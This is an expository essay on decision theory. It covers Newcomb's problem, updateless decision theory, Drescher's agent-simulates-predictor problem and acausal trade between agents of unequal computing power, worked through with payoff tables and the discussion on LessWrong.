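# Agent-simulates-predictor problems and acausal trade between agents of unequal power

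## Newcomb's problem, acausal trade and the kinds of unequal power

Acausal trade is an exchange between agents who cannot interact, in which each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. In the simplest cases, the agents understand each other equally well, often because they are copies of one another. Problems arise when one agent has enough computing power to work out exactly what the other will do before making its own choice. Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about a choice that somebody has already predicted, helps explain why.

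### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

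| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and philosophers learned of it from Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Nozick put it to friends and students, and almost all found the answer obvious, but they split about evenly over what it was. Readers who wrote to Martin Gardner after his *Scientific American* column on the problem favoured one box by 5 to 2, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002).

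Under causal decision theory, an agent weighs only what its act causes. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change the contents of the box. If the million is there with probability *p*, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × *p*. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes.

Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent performs it. Here the act is strong evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes one box can expect $990,000 and an agent that takes both can expect $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. With these sums, the same choice follows for any accuracy above 50.05%.

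The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports that causal theorists answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. They can also concede that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor arrives, even though one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are set out.

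In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the act worth performing is the one that the disposition worth having would produce. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) separates the theory into two parts. The first is policy selection: the agent chooses a whole mapping from what it may learn to what it will do, judges that mapping from its standpoint before any observations, and then acts on it. Second, the agent treats its choice as the output of an algorithm and counts the effects of that output wherever it matters. A predictor has to run the agent's algorithm or reason about it, so if the algorithm outputs "one box", the predictor will tend to have expected one box. A UDT agent therefore takes one box.

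UDT agrees with evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem, but the two disagree in counterfactual mugging, a case from Dai's post. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. Once the agent sees heads, paying gains it nothing, so an agent following either causal or evidential decision theory refuses. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that such an agent would have seen the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss. The UDT agent pays, because the policy of paying is worth $4,950 more on average than the policy of refusing.

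The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, gives "insane recommendations" in several cases, including a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. His objection is directly relevant to strong agents, because an agent that has computed the prediction is in much the same position as one that can see into both boxes.

### Trade without contact

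The Prisoner's Dilemma links Newcomb's problem to trade. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Soares and Fallenstein consider two identical deterministic agents who know that they are identical. A causal decision theorist gives the other player some fixed probability *p* of cooperating, calculates that cooperation is worth 2*p* and defection 2*p* + 1, and defects. But identical programs produce identical outputs, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects. The only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 2 to each agent, and mutual defection, worth 1, so a UDT agent cooperates.

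Acausal trade extends this to agents that are not copies. According to the entry on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this literature first appeared, the agents may want different things, and neither has to know for certain that the other exists. In the entry's example, agent T cares mostly about time as a resource, and agent S cares mostly about space. T is in a universe with plenty of space and little time, and S is in a universe with plenty of time and little space.

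Suppose T's universe is worth 1 to T if T uses it for its own purposes, and 10 to S if T runs it for S's benefit. Likewise, S's universe is worth 1 to S if S keeps it, and 10 to T if S runs it for T's benefit. Each gets 1 if both keep their universes and 10 if both give them. If T keeps while S gives, T gets 11 and S gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma again, except that the players have different goals and live in different universes.

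In ordinary trade, T would have reasons not to cheat, because S could take it to court, refuse to deal with it again or warn others about it. These all require later contact, and here there is none. Instead, S acts as a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates only if it expects the other side to cooperate. Suppose that S predicts T correctly with probability *a*. If T gives, it can expect 10*a*. If T keeps, it gets its own 1 for certain and can also expect 10(1 − *a*) from the times when S guesses wrong. Giving is better whenever *a* is above 0.55. The more accurate S is, the less T gains by cheating, so accurate prediction discourages cheating as a contract would in ordinary trade.

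One objection is that T could let S form its prediction and then back out at the last moment. The reply in LessWrong's entry is that a good enough predictor would foresee this too, which is convincing only to the extent that S predicts well. The arithmetic above also assumes that T still regards its choice as bearing on what S does.

Each party also has to allow for the chance that the other doesn't exist. *Acausal trade*, the introduction to a series of posts, models the agents as occupants of separate rooms. Each agent exists only with some probability and may give up some of its own utility to raise another's. In the example of T and S, if S predicts perfectly but exists only with probability *q*, giving is worth 10*q* to T and keeping is worth 1, so T should give if *q* is above one in ten.

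It also matters whether the parties ever meet. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, contrasts a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of oneself in the next room with the same game against a copy in the next universe. The player will interact with the first copy after both have decided but will never interact with the second, and Armstrong reserves the phrase "fully" acausal for the second case. He drew the distinction because he had a simple method for breaking acausal trade that worked on partners in different universes but failed on partners in adjacent rooms. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in a comment that the underlying phenomenon is the same and only the circumstances differ. He seems to be right about the moment of choice, since both players have only predictions to go on, but the circumstances affect what happens afterwards. For instance, when one agent lives in the other's future,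 the later one may be able to check what the earlier one did, while the earlier one can only guess what the later one will do.

### Computing power, proof strength and resources

LessWrong's entry says that acausal trade works only between parties "close enough in power". Power can mean at least three things here, and writers on the subject often switch between them.

**Computing power** is the number of calculation steps an agent can carry out before it has to choose. A strong agent has a copy of its partner's program and enough computing power to run it to the end and learn the partner's choice. A weak agent can only reason about its partner in general terms. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent choosing between the boxes is strong and the predictor is weak.

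An agent that is weak in this sense can still be a good predictor. One can know that a chess program will win without being able to work out its moves. *Acausal normalcy* makes the related point that two agents need far less computation to write out arguments or formal proofs about each other than to simulate each other. If each simulates the other in full, every simulation has to contain another and the process never ends, whereas an argument can be finite. So a weak agent may be quite certain that its partner takes advantage of anyone it can, without having computed any of the partner's choices.

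**Proof strength** is how much an agent's axioms can prove. For example, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), which covers most of mathematics, is much stronger than Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms for the whole numbers. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about the whole numbers is true. PA has no proof of any length that ZFC is sound in this sense, so a faster computer would not help.

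In the same problem, each party can have more of one kind of power. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes an agent that searches through all proofs in PA, however long, and a predictor that searches through proofs in ZFC only up to a certain length. The agent has more computing power and can establish anything that follows from running the predictor. The predictor has stronger axioms and can know that the agent's reasoning is sound, while the agent cannot know the same about the predictor's. There is no good answer to which of them is more powerful unless the kind of power is specified.

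**Material resources** are what each side has to offer. Suppose that S's universe, in the earlier example, is so small that T would gain only 0.8 from a trade in which it gives up something worth 1. There is then no deal, however well T and S predict each other. A shortage of resources is a simpler obstacle than a difference in computing power, which can stop the parties from trading even when both would gain.

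The agent with more computing power need not control more resources either. In Drescher's variant, the weak predictor controls the million dollars and the strong agent hopes to receive it.

### Logical uncertainty

The strong agent and the weak one differ in their logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not yet computed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Somebody who knows exactly which program the computer runs may still be unsure of the output, either because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and they have not worked it out. Only the second is logical uncertainty, because the program already fixes the answer and enough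 thinking would reveal it, whereas no amount of thinking would reveal how the coin landed.

Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. If the digit in question is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner would have to be as certain about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, such a reasoner knows all the consequences of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does. Someone who has not done the calculation should give "the digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%, and Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that learns to assign such probabilities.

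Dai's original statement of UDT left this problem open. He assumed that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimated how likely various consequences of its choice were, but did not explain how it might work. This gap is tolerable when the agent cannot compute its partner's choice. The partner's program has a definite output, but the agent does not know it, and can reasonably think it is more likely to be "give" if its own output is "give". An agent that runs the partner's program no longer has this uncertainty. It knows the output just as it knows the result of the coin toss in counterfactual mugging, except that it learned the output by calculation. UDT tells an agent to choose its policy as if it had not yet made its observations, but it is much less clear whether the agent should also ignore the results of its calculations.

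In the trade between T and S, each gives because it expects the other to give, and each bases that expectation partly on what it is about to do itself. What happens to the deal if T can compute S's choice by running S's program, but S cannot run T's?

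## A strong agent facing a weak predictor

Wei Dai and others first encountered this difficulty in Prisoner's Dilemmas between players with unequal computing power. In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher turned it into a version of Newcomb's problem, which is simpler because only one party has preferences. Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, posted Drescher's text in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). The problem is known as "agent simulates predictor".

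The boxes and the sums of money are the same as before, but the predictor and the agent are different. The predictor knows which decision theory the agent follows and roughly how much computing power the agent has. It predicts the agent's choice from these facts by general reasoning, without running the agent's program. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole program before choosing.

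### How the agent loses the million

Suppose the agent runs the predictor's program and the output is "one box". The agent now gives that output a probability of 1, which stays at 1 whatever the agent supposes about its own choice. So it calculates that the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,001,000. If the output is "two boxes", the same calculation gives $0 and $1,000. Both boxes are worth $1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both.

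In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the argument for one-boxing is that the opaque box is more likely to be full if the agent takes only that box. Once the agent has run the predictor's program, it knows whether the box is full, so the probability no longer depends on its choice.

The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it can still predict the agent's choice, because the agent's reasoning is short and reaches the same conclusion whatever the predictor's output is. The predictor only has to know that the agent will compute this output and then treat it as fixed. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

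The agent then runs the program, finds that the output is "two boxes", takes both and leaves with $1,000. The agent and the predictor have each predicted the other correctly. An agent with the same theory but less computing power would have stayed unsure of the output, regarded its own choice as bearing on it, and taken one box. The predictor could have followed that reasoning too and would have put the million in, so the strong agent's extra computing power has cost it $999,000.

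Drescher concluded that the agent would do better with a different decision theory, under which it takes only one box here and the predictor can tell that it will. If the agent takes one box for reasons too complicated for the predictor to follow, that box may well be empty.

Agents that follow other theories can lose the million in the same way. A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* argues that AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, would work out whether the opaque box was full even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and would then take both boxes. The predictor could easily foresee this, so AIXI would also get $1,000.

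### Observations and deductions

UDT's failure here is surprising, because Dai designed it for situations in which learning more can lead an agent to abandon a good policy. In counterfactual mugging, a UDT agent sees that the coin has landed heads and pays the $100 anyway. We might expect it to take one box for the same reason, even after finding out that the box is empty, but it doesn't.

A LessWrong user put this question to Slepnev in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, which he posted as cousin_it (2010). Slepnev answered that UDT agents, as formalised up to then, look for a proof that taking one box leads the predictor to expect one box, but would not find such a proof. To find it, an agent would have to know that it would use only a small fraction of its computing power, and it does not know that.

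In Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is a program that receives an input, here the result of the coin toss, and returns an action. It chooses an action for the input it received, but it ignores the fact that the coin landed heads by judging each action by what would follow in all the worlds it initially considered, including those where the coin landed tails.

To judge an action, though, the agent has to estimate what the predictor will do if the agent's program returns that action. Dai has the agent look inside the predictor's code and consult its own "mathematical intuition". A weak agent will conclude that the predictor is more likely to expect one box if the agent takes one box. A strong agent will run the code and get the same prediction for every action. The agent never receives the prediction as an input, so it has no step at which to set the prediction aside.

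Dai returned to the 2010 discussion in 2023. He wrote that even UDT1.1, a later version of his theory that selects a whole mapping from inputs to actions at once, "is not updateless with regard to logical facts". Given enough computing power, he said, it will inevitably simulate the predictor and update on what it finds.

One remedy is logical updatelessness, in which the agent chooses its policy as if it had not yet done certain computations. Dai called this the seemingly obvious implication, but added that nobody knew how to do it without running into other problems. One such problem comes up in a variant of counterfactual mugging that Slepnev discusses in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014). The predictor replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as a digit of pi, that the agent could check by a long calculation. Slepnev thought that paying was probably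 still right, but he could not derive that answer from his model.

An agent can weigh the world where a real coin landed heads against the world where it landed tails because both make sense, but when a digit of pi replaces the coin, one of the two worlds is impossible. Slepnev asked how anyone could know that calculating the digit by another method in that world would give the same result, rather than "blow up the calculator or something". An agent faces the same problem when it imagines the predictor's program returning an output other than its actual one, since what the program outputs is also a mathematical fact.

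Schwarz finds this gap in functional decision theory as well. An agent following that theory supposes that its own decision function returns something it does not in fact return, and Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed the theory, do not explain how to work out what would follow. When the predictor runs a copy of the agent, the copy's output should fairly clearly change along with the agent's. It is much less clear what should change when the predictor relies on general reasoning instead of a copy. Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is at least possible. This seems to suit a predictor that reasons about kinds of agents, but an agent that has already computed the prediction also knows which kind the predictor took it for.

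The same user suggested to Slepnev that the agent might just decline to run the predictor's program. Slepnev replied that the existing versions of UDT had "no concept of 'stop thinking'". He also wanted a general theory that would give the right answer without special instructions for this case. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in these discussions, later said he preferred a version of the problem in which the agent can choose whether to simulate the predictor and whether to use the result. Deciding what to compute is then part of the problem, and attempts to make UDT choose its policy early start from a similar idea.

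### Whether the story contradicts itself

Some readers of *Example decision theory problem* thought the case made no sense. One pointed out that the story relies on two assumptions. To work out what the predictor does, we assume that it foresees the agent's choice. To work out what the agent does, we assume that the simulated predictor would behave the same way whatever the agent chose. The predictor therefore seems both to respond to the agent and not to respond to it.

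But the set-up includes only the assumption about foresight, which holds in the story because the predictor expects two-boxing and the agent takes both boxes. The other assumption is part of the agent's reasoning. That reasoning may be wrong, as Drescher thought, but an agent's mistake doesn't make the story contradictory.

Nesov raised a subtler objection in the 2010 thread. On his view the predictor is in effect a rock, because its output does not depend on the agent's decision. The problem stipulates that the rock has "two boxes" written on it instead of "one box". An agent facing such a rock should take both boxes, and its getting only $1,000 is not paradoxical.

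Drescher agreed that the output did not depend on the decision in UDT's sense of "depend". He doubted that this was the right sense for making decisions, and said that UDT's own use of it "is insufficient reason to agree". Nesov answered that the arguments for UDT's notion of dependence might prove strong enough to settle this case too.

Dai later replied to Nesov that the predictor is nothing like a rock, because it reaches its answer by reasoning about the agent. It knows that the agent follows UDT1.1, that UDT1.1 updates on logical facts, and that the agent will therefore take both boxes whatever the prediction is. Dai's argument seems stronger to me as far as the agent's theory is concerned, because this predictor would give a different answer about an agent with a different theory, while the words on a rock would stay the same. Nesov is still right that, for the agent as it is, the output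 is already fixed.

Others complained that the problem does not say what happens if the predictor reaches no conclusion. Slepnev accepted this in 2014 and guessed that the predictor should then leave the opaque box empty. The formal versions of the problem specify these details. The gap does not affect Drescher's story, because the predictor in it does reach a conclusion.

### Whether it is only the transparent version

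In the comments on Slepnev's 2014 post, a user called lackofcheese argued that an agent that can simulate the predictor is in the same position as one that can see into both boxes. If so, policy selection already gives the answer. The agent has two possible responses to each of the two predictions, "one box" and "two boxes", so there are four policies to compare.

| Policy | Chance that the opaque box is full | Expected payoff |
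|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the prediction | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever the prediction | 0 | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor expected | *x* | $1,000 + $999,000 × *x* |
| Do the opposite of what the predictor expected | *y* | $1,001,000 × *y* |

The problem does not fix *x* or *y*. If the agent always does what the predictor expected, either prediction will come true, so the predictor could make either, and if the agent always does the opposite, neither will come true. Lackofcheese guessed that the natural reading of Drescher's problem sets both chances to zero, but the result hardly depends on this. Always taking one box is at least as good as any other policy unless *y* is above 1000/1001, which would mean that the predictor almost always fills the box for an agent that does the opposite of what it predicts.

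Slepnev was not satisfied, and replied that logical uncertainty had to be tackled "head on, rather than kept unspecified behind diagrams". His own model was a game tree that branches at chance events and at the player's decisions. He had already written in the post that it could not represent this problem, because "logical uncertainty is the whole point".

I think this reply succeeds. In the table, the agent sees the prediction after it has adopted a policy, and UDT can handle that. But the strong agent computes the prediction while it is evaluating the policies. By the time it finishes, it has only one prediction to consider, and the row for taking one box no longer shows $1,000,000. Lackofcheese conceded much of this, granting that diagrams do not settle the question without a theory of why they should be drawn one way rather than another.

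The two problems also differ in what the predictor does. In Drescher's original version with transparent boxes, as Slepnev recalled it, the predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, so an agent that likes to prove predictors wrong cannot create a paradox. The weak predictor makes an unconditional prediction of what the agent will do, which the strong agent can work out and contradict. Slepnev wondered whether the problem with the strong agent needed the same fix.

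### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well in every situation, because someone could always set up a situation that punishes it. The paper that introduced functional decision theory gives the example of a problem that punishes everyone who doesn't choose the alphabetically first option. According to the same paper, Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not to how the agent decides it.

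In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong doubted that this defence extends to Drescher's case. A weak predictor can predict an agent only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, and otherwise may make a mistake, so the way the agent thinks affects what it gets. A comment on *Example decision theory problem* argues similarly that the world may respond to an agent's strategy, meaning what the agent does given each observation, but not to the theory that produced the strategy. On that view, a predictor that reasons about the agent's theory makes the problem ill-posed.

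Leong's worry applies to an agent that takes one box for reasons too complicated for the predictor to follow. Such an agent would make the choice the predictor rewards but get no reward. The worry doesn't apply to Drescher's agent, because the predictor understands that agent and correctly predicts that it will take both boxes.

Dai replied to Leong that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. He thought Drescher had drawn this one from bargaining, where a party known to predict well can do worse. Leong answered that the real world can be unfair too. In some games, being too rational gives the other players a reason to remove you, and he considered this a fact of life rather than a flaw in anyone's decision theory.

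They also disagreed about whether a solution would be worth having. Leong suspected that a theory that did well on this problem would do badly on others. Dai suggested combining two theories, with the agent first identifying the kind of problem it faces and then applying whichever theory handles that kind well. This proposal is incomplete, because the agent would have to recognise the problem before computing the prediction, and the predictor would have to be able to tell that the agent would not go on to compute it.

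Slepnev had described three basically equivalent classes of problem that are fair to UDT, but none covers ordinary programs with limited computing power. He told Leong that Drescher's problem did not seem fair in spirit and that the question was open. Another user, jessicata, thought it could be fair in a long series of such encounters, where both parties know how all the earlier ones turned out. If the predictor is a logical inductor, it will eventually learn what the agent tends to do, however complicated the agent's program is. After that, only the agent's policy affects its winnings. This answers Leong's objection for the series, but an agent that meets a predictor only once has no such record to rely on.

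### The case for taking both boxes

When the strong agent chooses, it knows that the opaque box is empty, so it would get nothing and forgo $1,000 by taking only that box. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays can at least say that its policy would have earned it $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. The strong agent can't make a similar argument, because the predictor's program could not have returned anything else. Schwarz's complaint about the version with transparent boxes therefore has more force here.

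Slepnev remarked in the 2010 thread that a human like him could win in this situation while UDT could not. Nesov rejected the comparison. He argued that the human and the UDT agent face different problems, because the predictor expects different things of them and the description of each problem already contains the outcome. The difference in outcomes therefore doesn't show which of them reasons better. Causal theorists defend two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem in much the same way, by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality.

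In the formal versions of the problem, the agent's axioms do not imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* accepted that the agent may therefore be right to take both boxes, but still found it worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would yield $0 and cannot prove that it would yield $1,000,000. The agent's reasoning about taking one box looks unreliable, even if its choice is right.

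A causal decision theorist can accept all of this, take both boxes, and regret that the predictor was so well informed. A defender of UDT will find this harder, because UDT recommends the act that the best disposition would produce. If the predictor can recognise an agent disposed to take one box, that disposition is worth $999,000 more than the strong agent's. UDT then fails by its own standard, even if taking both boxes is right once the agent has computed the prediction.

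This argument depends on what the predictor can recognise. If it assumes that every agent with so much computing power takes both boxes, and never checks whether a particular agent might take only the opaque one, then the opaque box will be empty whatever the agent's disposition. In that case, every theory considered so far recommends taking both.

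## A trade in which one side can compute the other's choice

Drescher's problem becomes a trade when a second player with its own preferences replaces the predictor. Unlike the predictor, this player has a stake in the outcome, because whatever it gives leaves it worse off.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this changes very little. In his version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two separated prisoners may each take a thousand dollars. Each receives a million if the other declines the thousand, much as the chooser in Newcomb's problem receives a million if the predictor expected one-boxing. Lewis pointed out that nobody has to make a prediction. The million only has to depend on a process that the chooser cannot influence and that tends to match the choice, and another person in the same position may well be such a process.

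Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, reports an objection that Lewis overlooked some asymmetries in what the parties know. Lewis's prisoners know equally little about each other, but a strong agent and a weak agent have unequal knowledge of each other.

The following trade is a made-up illustration. Each side can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. Paying is cooperating and keeping the money is defecting. The strong agent's payoffs are:

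| | Weak agent cooperates | Weak agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent cooperates | *b* − *c* | −*c* |
| Strong agent defects | *b* | 0 |

The weak agent's payoffs are the mirror image, so both agents do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agents never have contact. The strong agent runs the weak agent's program before choosing, and the weak agent knows how the strong agent makes decisions.

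### Why the strong agent defects

Suppose first that the strong agent has not yet run the program. Under evidential decision theory, it estimates the probability *p* that the weak agent cooperates if the strong agent cooperates, and the probability *p′* that the weak agent cooperates if the strong agent defects. Cooperating is worth *pb* − *c* and defecting is worth *p′b*, so the strong agent cooperates if (*p* − *p′*)*b* is greater than *c*. Under causal decision theory, *p* and *p′* are always equal, so the strong agent defects.

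Once the strong agent has run the program, the evidential calculation gives the same answer as the causal one. If the output is "cooperate", *p* and *p′* are both 1, and if it is "defect", they are both 0. Defecting is better by *c* in both cases. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, the strong agent gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting if its partner will cooperate, and −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting if its partner will defect.

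The problem arises because only one agent can predict the other. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) gives the example of Betazoids, a science-fiction species who can read each other's minds. They cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because any change of strategy by one brings a change by the other, so neither can treat the other's strategy as "frozen and fixed". The strong agent can treat the weak agent's strategy as fixed because it has already computed the weak agent's choice. Like the Betazoids, two identical programs can cooperate, even if neither has computed anything about the other.

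People behave somewhat similarly when they learn the other player's choice. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, cite an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, against 63% when they did not. Capraro and Halpern suggest that players believe their intentions are partly visible to others. A player who means to cooperate and then considers defecting worries that the partner will notice and defect too. A player who already knows the partner's choice has no such worry, so the model predicts that this player "defects for sure".

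### A partner that always cooperates

The simplest weak partner cooperates with everyone. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which studies programs that read each other's source code, calls this partner CooperateBot. The strong agent gets *b* by defecting against it and *b* − *c* by cooperating. Choosing a policy in advance makes no difference, because this partner would cooperate under any policy. Nesov's comparison of the predictor to a rock is accurate here, though it was doubtful for Drescher's problem.

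So the strong agent defects and loses nothing by it, while the weak agent gives up *c* and gets nothing back. UDT, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory all recommend that the strong agent defect here. Barasz and colleagues consider it a defect in one of their own programs that it cooperates with CooperateBot, since it could have defected and still received the benefit.

The strong agent has to know whether its partner always cooperates or cooperates because it expects cooperation. Both kinds of partner can return the output "cooperate", so running the program once doesn't distinguish them. The strong agent also has to find out what the program would have returned if it had been reasoning about a different agent, such as one that always defects. PrudentBot, another of the programs that Barasz and colleagues describe, makes a check of this kind before it cooperates. A strong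 agent that looks only at the output may mistake a conditional cooperator for an unconditional one and conclude that it can safely defect, when its disposition to defect would have lost it the deal.

Defecting against unconditional cooperators may also hurt the strong agent indirectly. A policy of defecting against them and cooperating with conditional cooperators is more complicated than cooperating with everyone, so a weak agent may find it harder to recognise as cooperative. The strong agent loses nothing with the partner it defects against, but it could lose something with others if they become less sure that it will cooperate with them.

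### A partner that cooperates only if it expects cooperation

The second partner is a conditional cooperator, like S in the earlier trade. Suppose it predicts the strong agent's policy correctly with probability *q*, whatever that policy is.

If the strong agent's policy is to cooperate, it always pays *c* and receives *b* with probability *q*, so it can expect *qb* − *c*. If its policy is to defect, it pays nothing and receives *b* only when the weak agent makes a mistake, so it can expect (1 − *q*)*b*. Cooperating is the better policy when

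*qb* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to (2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*.

With *c* = 1, the weak agent's accuracy must exceed 0.75 if *b* = 2 and about 0.95 if *b* = 1.1. The table also gives the strong agent's expected payoffs when the weak agent is right 90% of the time.

| Benefit *b*, with *c* = 1 | Accuracy must exceed | Policy of cooperating, at *q* = 0.9 | Policy of defecting, at *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
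| 10 | 0.55 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | about 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The first row has the same stakes and threshold as the trade between T and S. A weak agent that predicts with 90% accuracy in all three rows can get a deal in the first two but not in the third.

Lewis stated an equivalent condition for Newcomb's problem. If *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million, declining the thousand has the higher expected value when the reliability of the process exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, which is 50.05% for these sums. Lewis would take the thousand however reliable the process was, and for him the formula only marks the reliability above which the two conceptions of rationality recommend different choices.

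Capraro and Halpern derive a similar condition from different assumptions. In their model, a player expects the partner to cooperate with probability *β*, and believes the partner would detect a switch to defection with probability *α* and defect in response. Cooperating is worth *βb* − *c* and switching is worth (1 − *α*)*βb*, so cooperation is rational when *αβb* > *c*. This matches the condition above if *αβ* equals 2*q* − 1. In both cases, the benefit counts only to the extent that the partner's cooperation depends on one's own.

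However, *α* is only what the player believes, and Capraro and Halpern say their results don't depend on what the partner would really do. They cite evidence that people overestimate how easily others can read them, which could lead people to cooperate with partners who can't actually read them. But a strong agent has the weak agent's program and can work out how often that program would mistake a defector for a cooperator, so the weak agent gains nothing by seeming more perceptive than it is.

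Lewis defined a predictor's reliability as the average of its chance of being correct if the agent takes the thousand and its chance of being correct if the agent declines. The same average matters in the trade. Suppose a weak agent assumes that all strong agents defect. It predicts every defector correctly and every cooperator incorrectly, so its average accuracy is 0.5, and no strong agent has a reason to cooperate with it. If nearly all strong agents do defect, the weak agent will still have an almost perfect record. A good record therefore does not show that a weak agent can support a trade, because the agent must also be able to recognise a strong agent that would cooperate.

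The strong agent can do better than always cooperating by running the weak agent's program and cooperating only if the output is "cooperate". If the weak agent recognises this policy with probability *q* and cooperates when it does, the strong agent can expect *q*(*b* − *c*), because it no longer cooperates when the weak agent has misjudged it. The condition weakens to (2*q* − 1)*b* > *qc*. With *c* = 1, the required accuracy drops from 0.75 to about 0.67 for *b* = 2, and from about 0.95 to about 0.92 for *b* = 1.1. Extra computing power helps the strong agent here, as long as it uses that power to check that its partner has cooperated and then cooperates as well.

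The trade must also be worthwhile for the weak agent, which depends on how common cooperative strong agents are. Suppose 10 in every 100 strong agents match their partner's choice in this way and the other 90 always defect. A weak agent with 90% accuracy will correctly expect cooperation from 9 of the 10 and wrongly expect it from 9 of the 90. When it expects cooperation, it is right only half the time. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, it would break even by cooperating in those cases. With *b* = 1.1, it would lose an average of 0.45 each time it cooperated, and would still lose slightly if half the strong agents were cooperative.

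This makes the trade fragile. When few strong agents cooperate, weak agents have less reason to act on a favourable prediction and may do better to refuse everyone. If they do, strong agents have no reason to cooperate either. The condition on *q* specifies when a strong agent should want to cooperate with a partner that responds to its policy, but it doesn't guarantee that such a partner will exist.

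### A partner that merely guesses

The third partner wants to cooperate only with cooperators but cannot predict what the strong agent will do, so it tosses a coin and cooperates on heads. Its accuracy is 0.5, so 2*q* − 1 is zero and the condition fails for every *b*. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 1,000, the strong agent's expected payoff is 499 if it cooperates and 500 if it defects.

A biased guess is no better. If the weak agent cooperates 90% of the time regardless of whom it faces, it is right about 90% of cooperators and 10% of defectors, and the average of the two is still 0.5. For the strong agent, this partner differs from the one that always cooperates only in that it sometimes defects. Whether the strong agent can compute the guess in advance doesn't matter, because the guess has no connection with the strong agent's policy.

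Lewis noted the same limit in a footnote. The two conceptions of rationality lead to the same choice if the other prisoner is too unlike oneself, if both prisoners tend to choose at random, or if the thousand is worth too much compared with the million. In each case, he wrote, "on any conception, it is rational to rat", meaning to take the thousand.

A weak agent that knows it is only guessing can work out that the strong agent has no reason to cooperate with it. The weak agent should then defect too, so neither agent gives up or gains anything.

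### What the weaker side needs

According to LessWrong's entry *Acausal trade*, unequal partners must be smart enough to predict each other, and the weaker must be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger. The illustration supports both claims, but it also shows that the requirements are connected.

To the strong agent, a partner with accuracy *q* that offers *b* is worth the same as a perfect predictor that offers (2*q* − 1)*b*. Poor prediction therefore has the same effect as a poor offer. A partner that is right 75% of the time loses half the value of its offer in this way, and one that is right 60% of the time loses four-fifths. The weak agent can make up for poor prediction by offering more:

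| Accuracy of the weak agent | Benefit it must offer for each unit of cost |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | more than 10 |
| 0.6 | more than 5 |
| 0.75 | more than 2 |
| 0.9 | more than 1.25 |
| 0.99 | more than about 1.02 |

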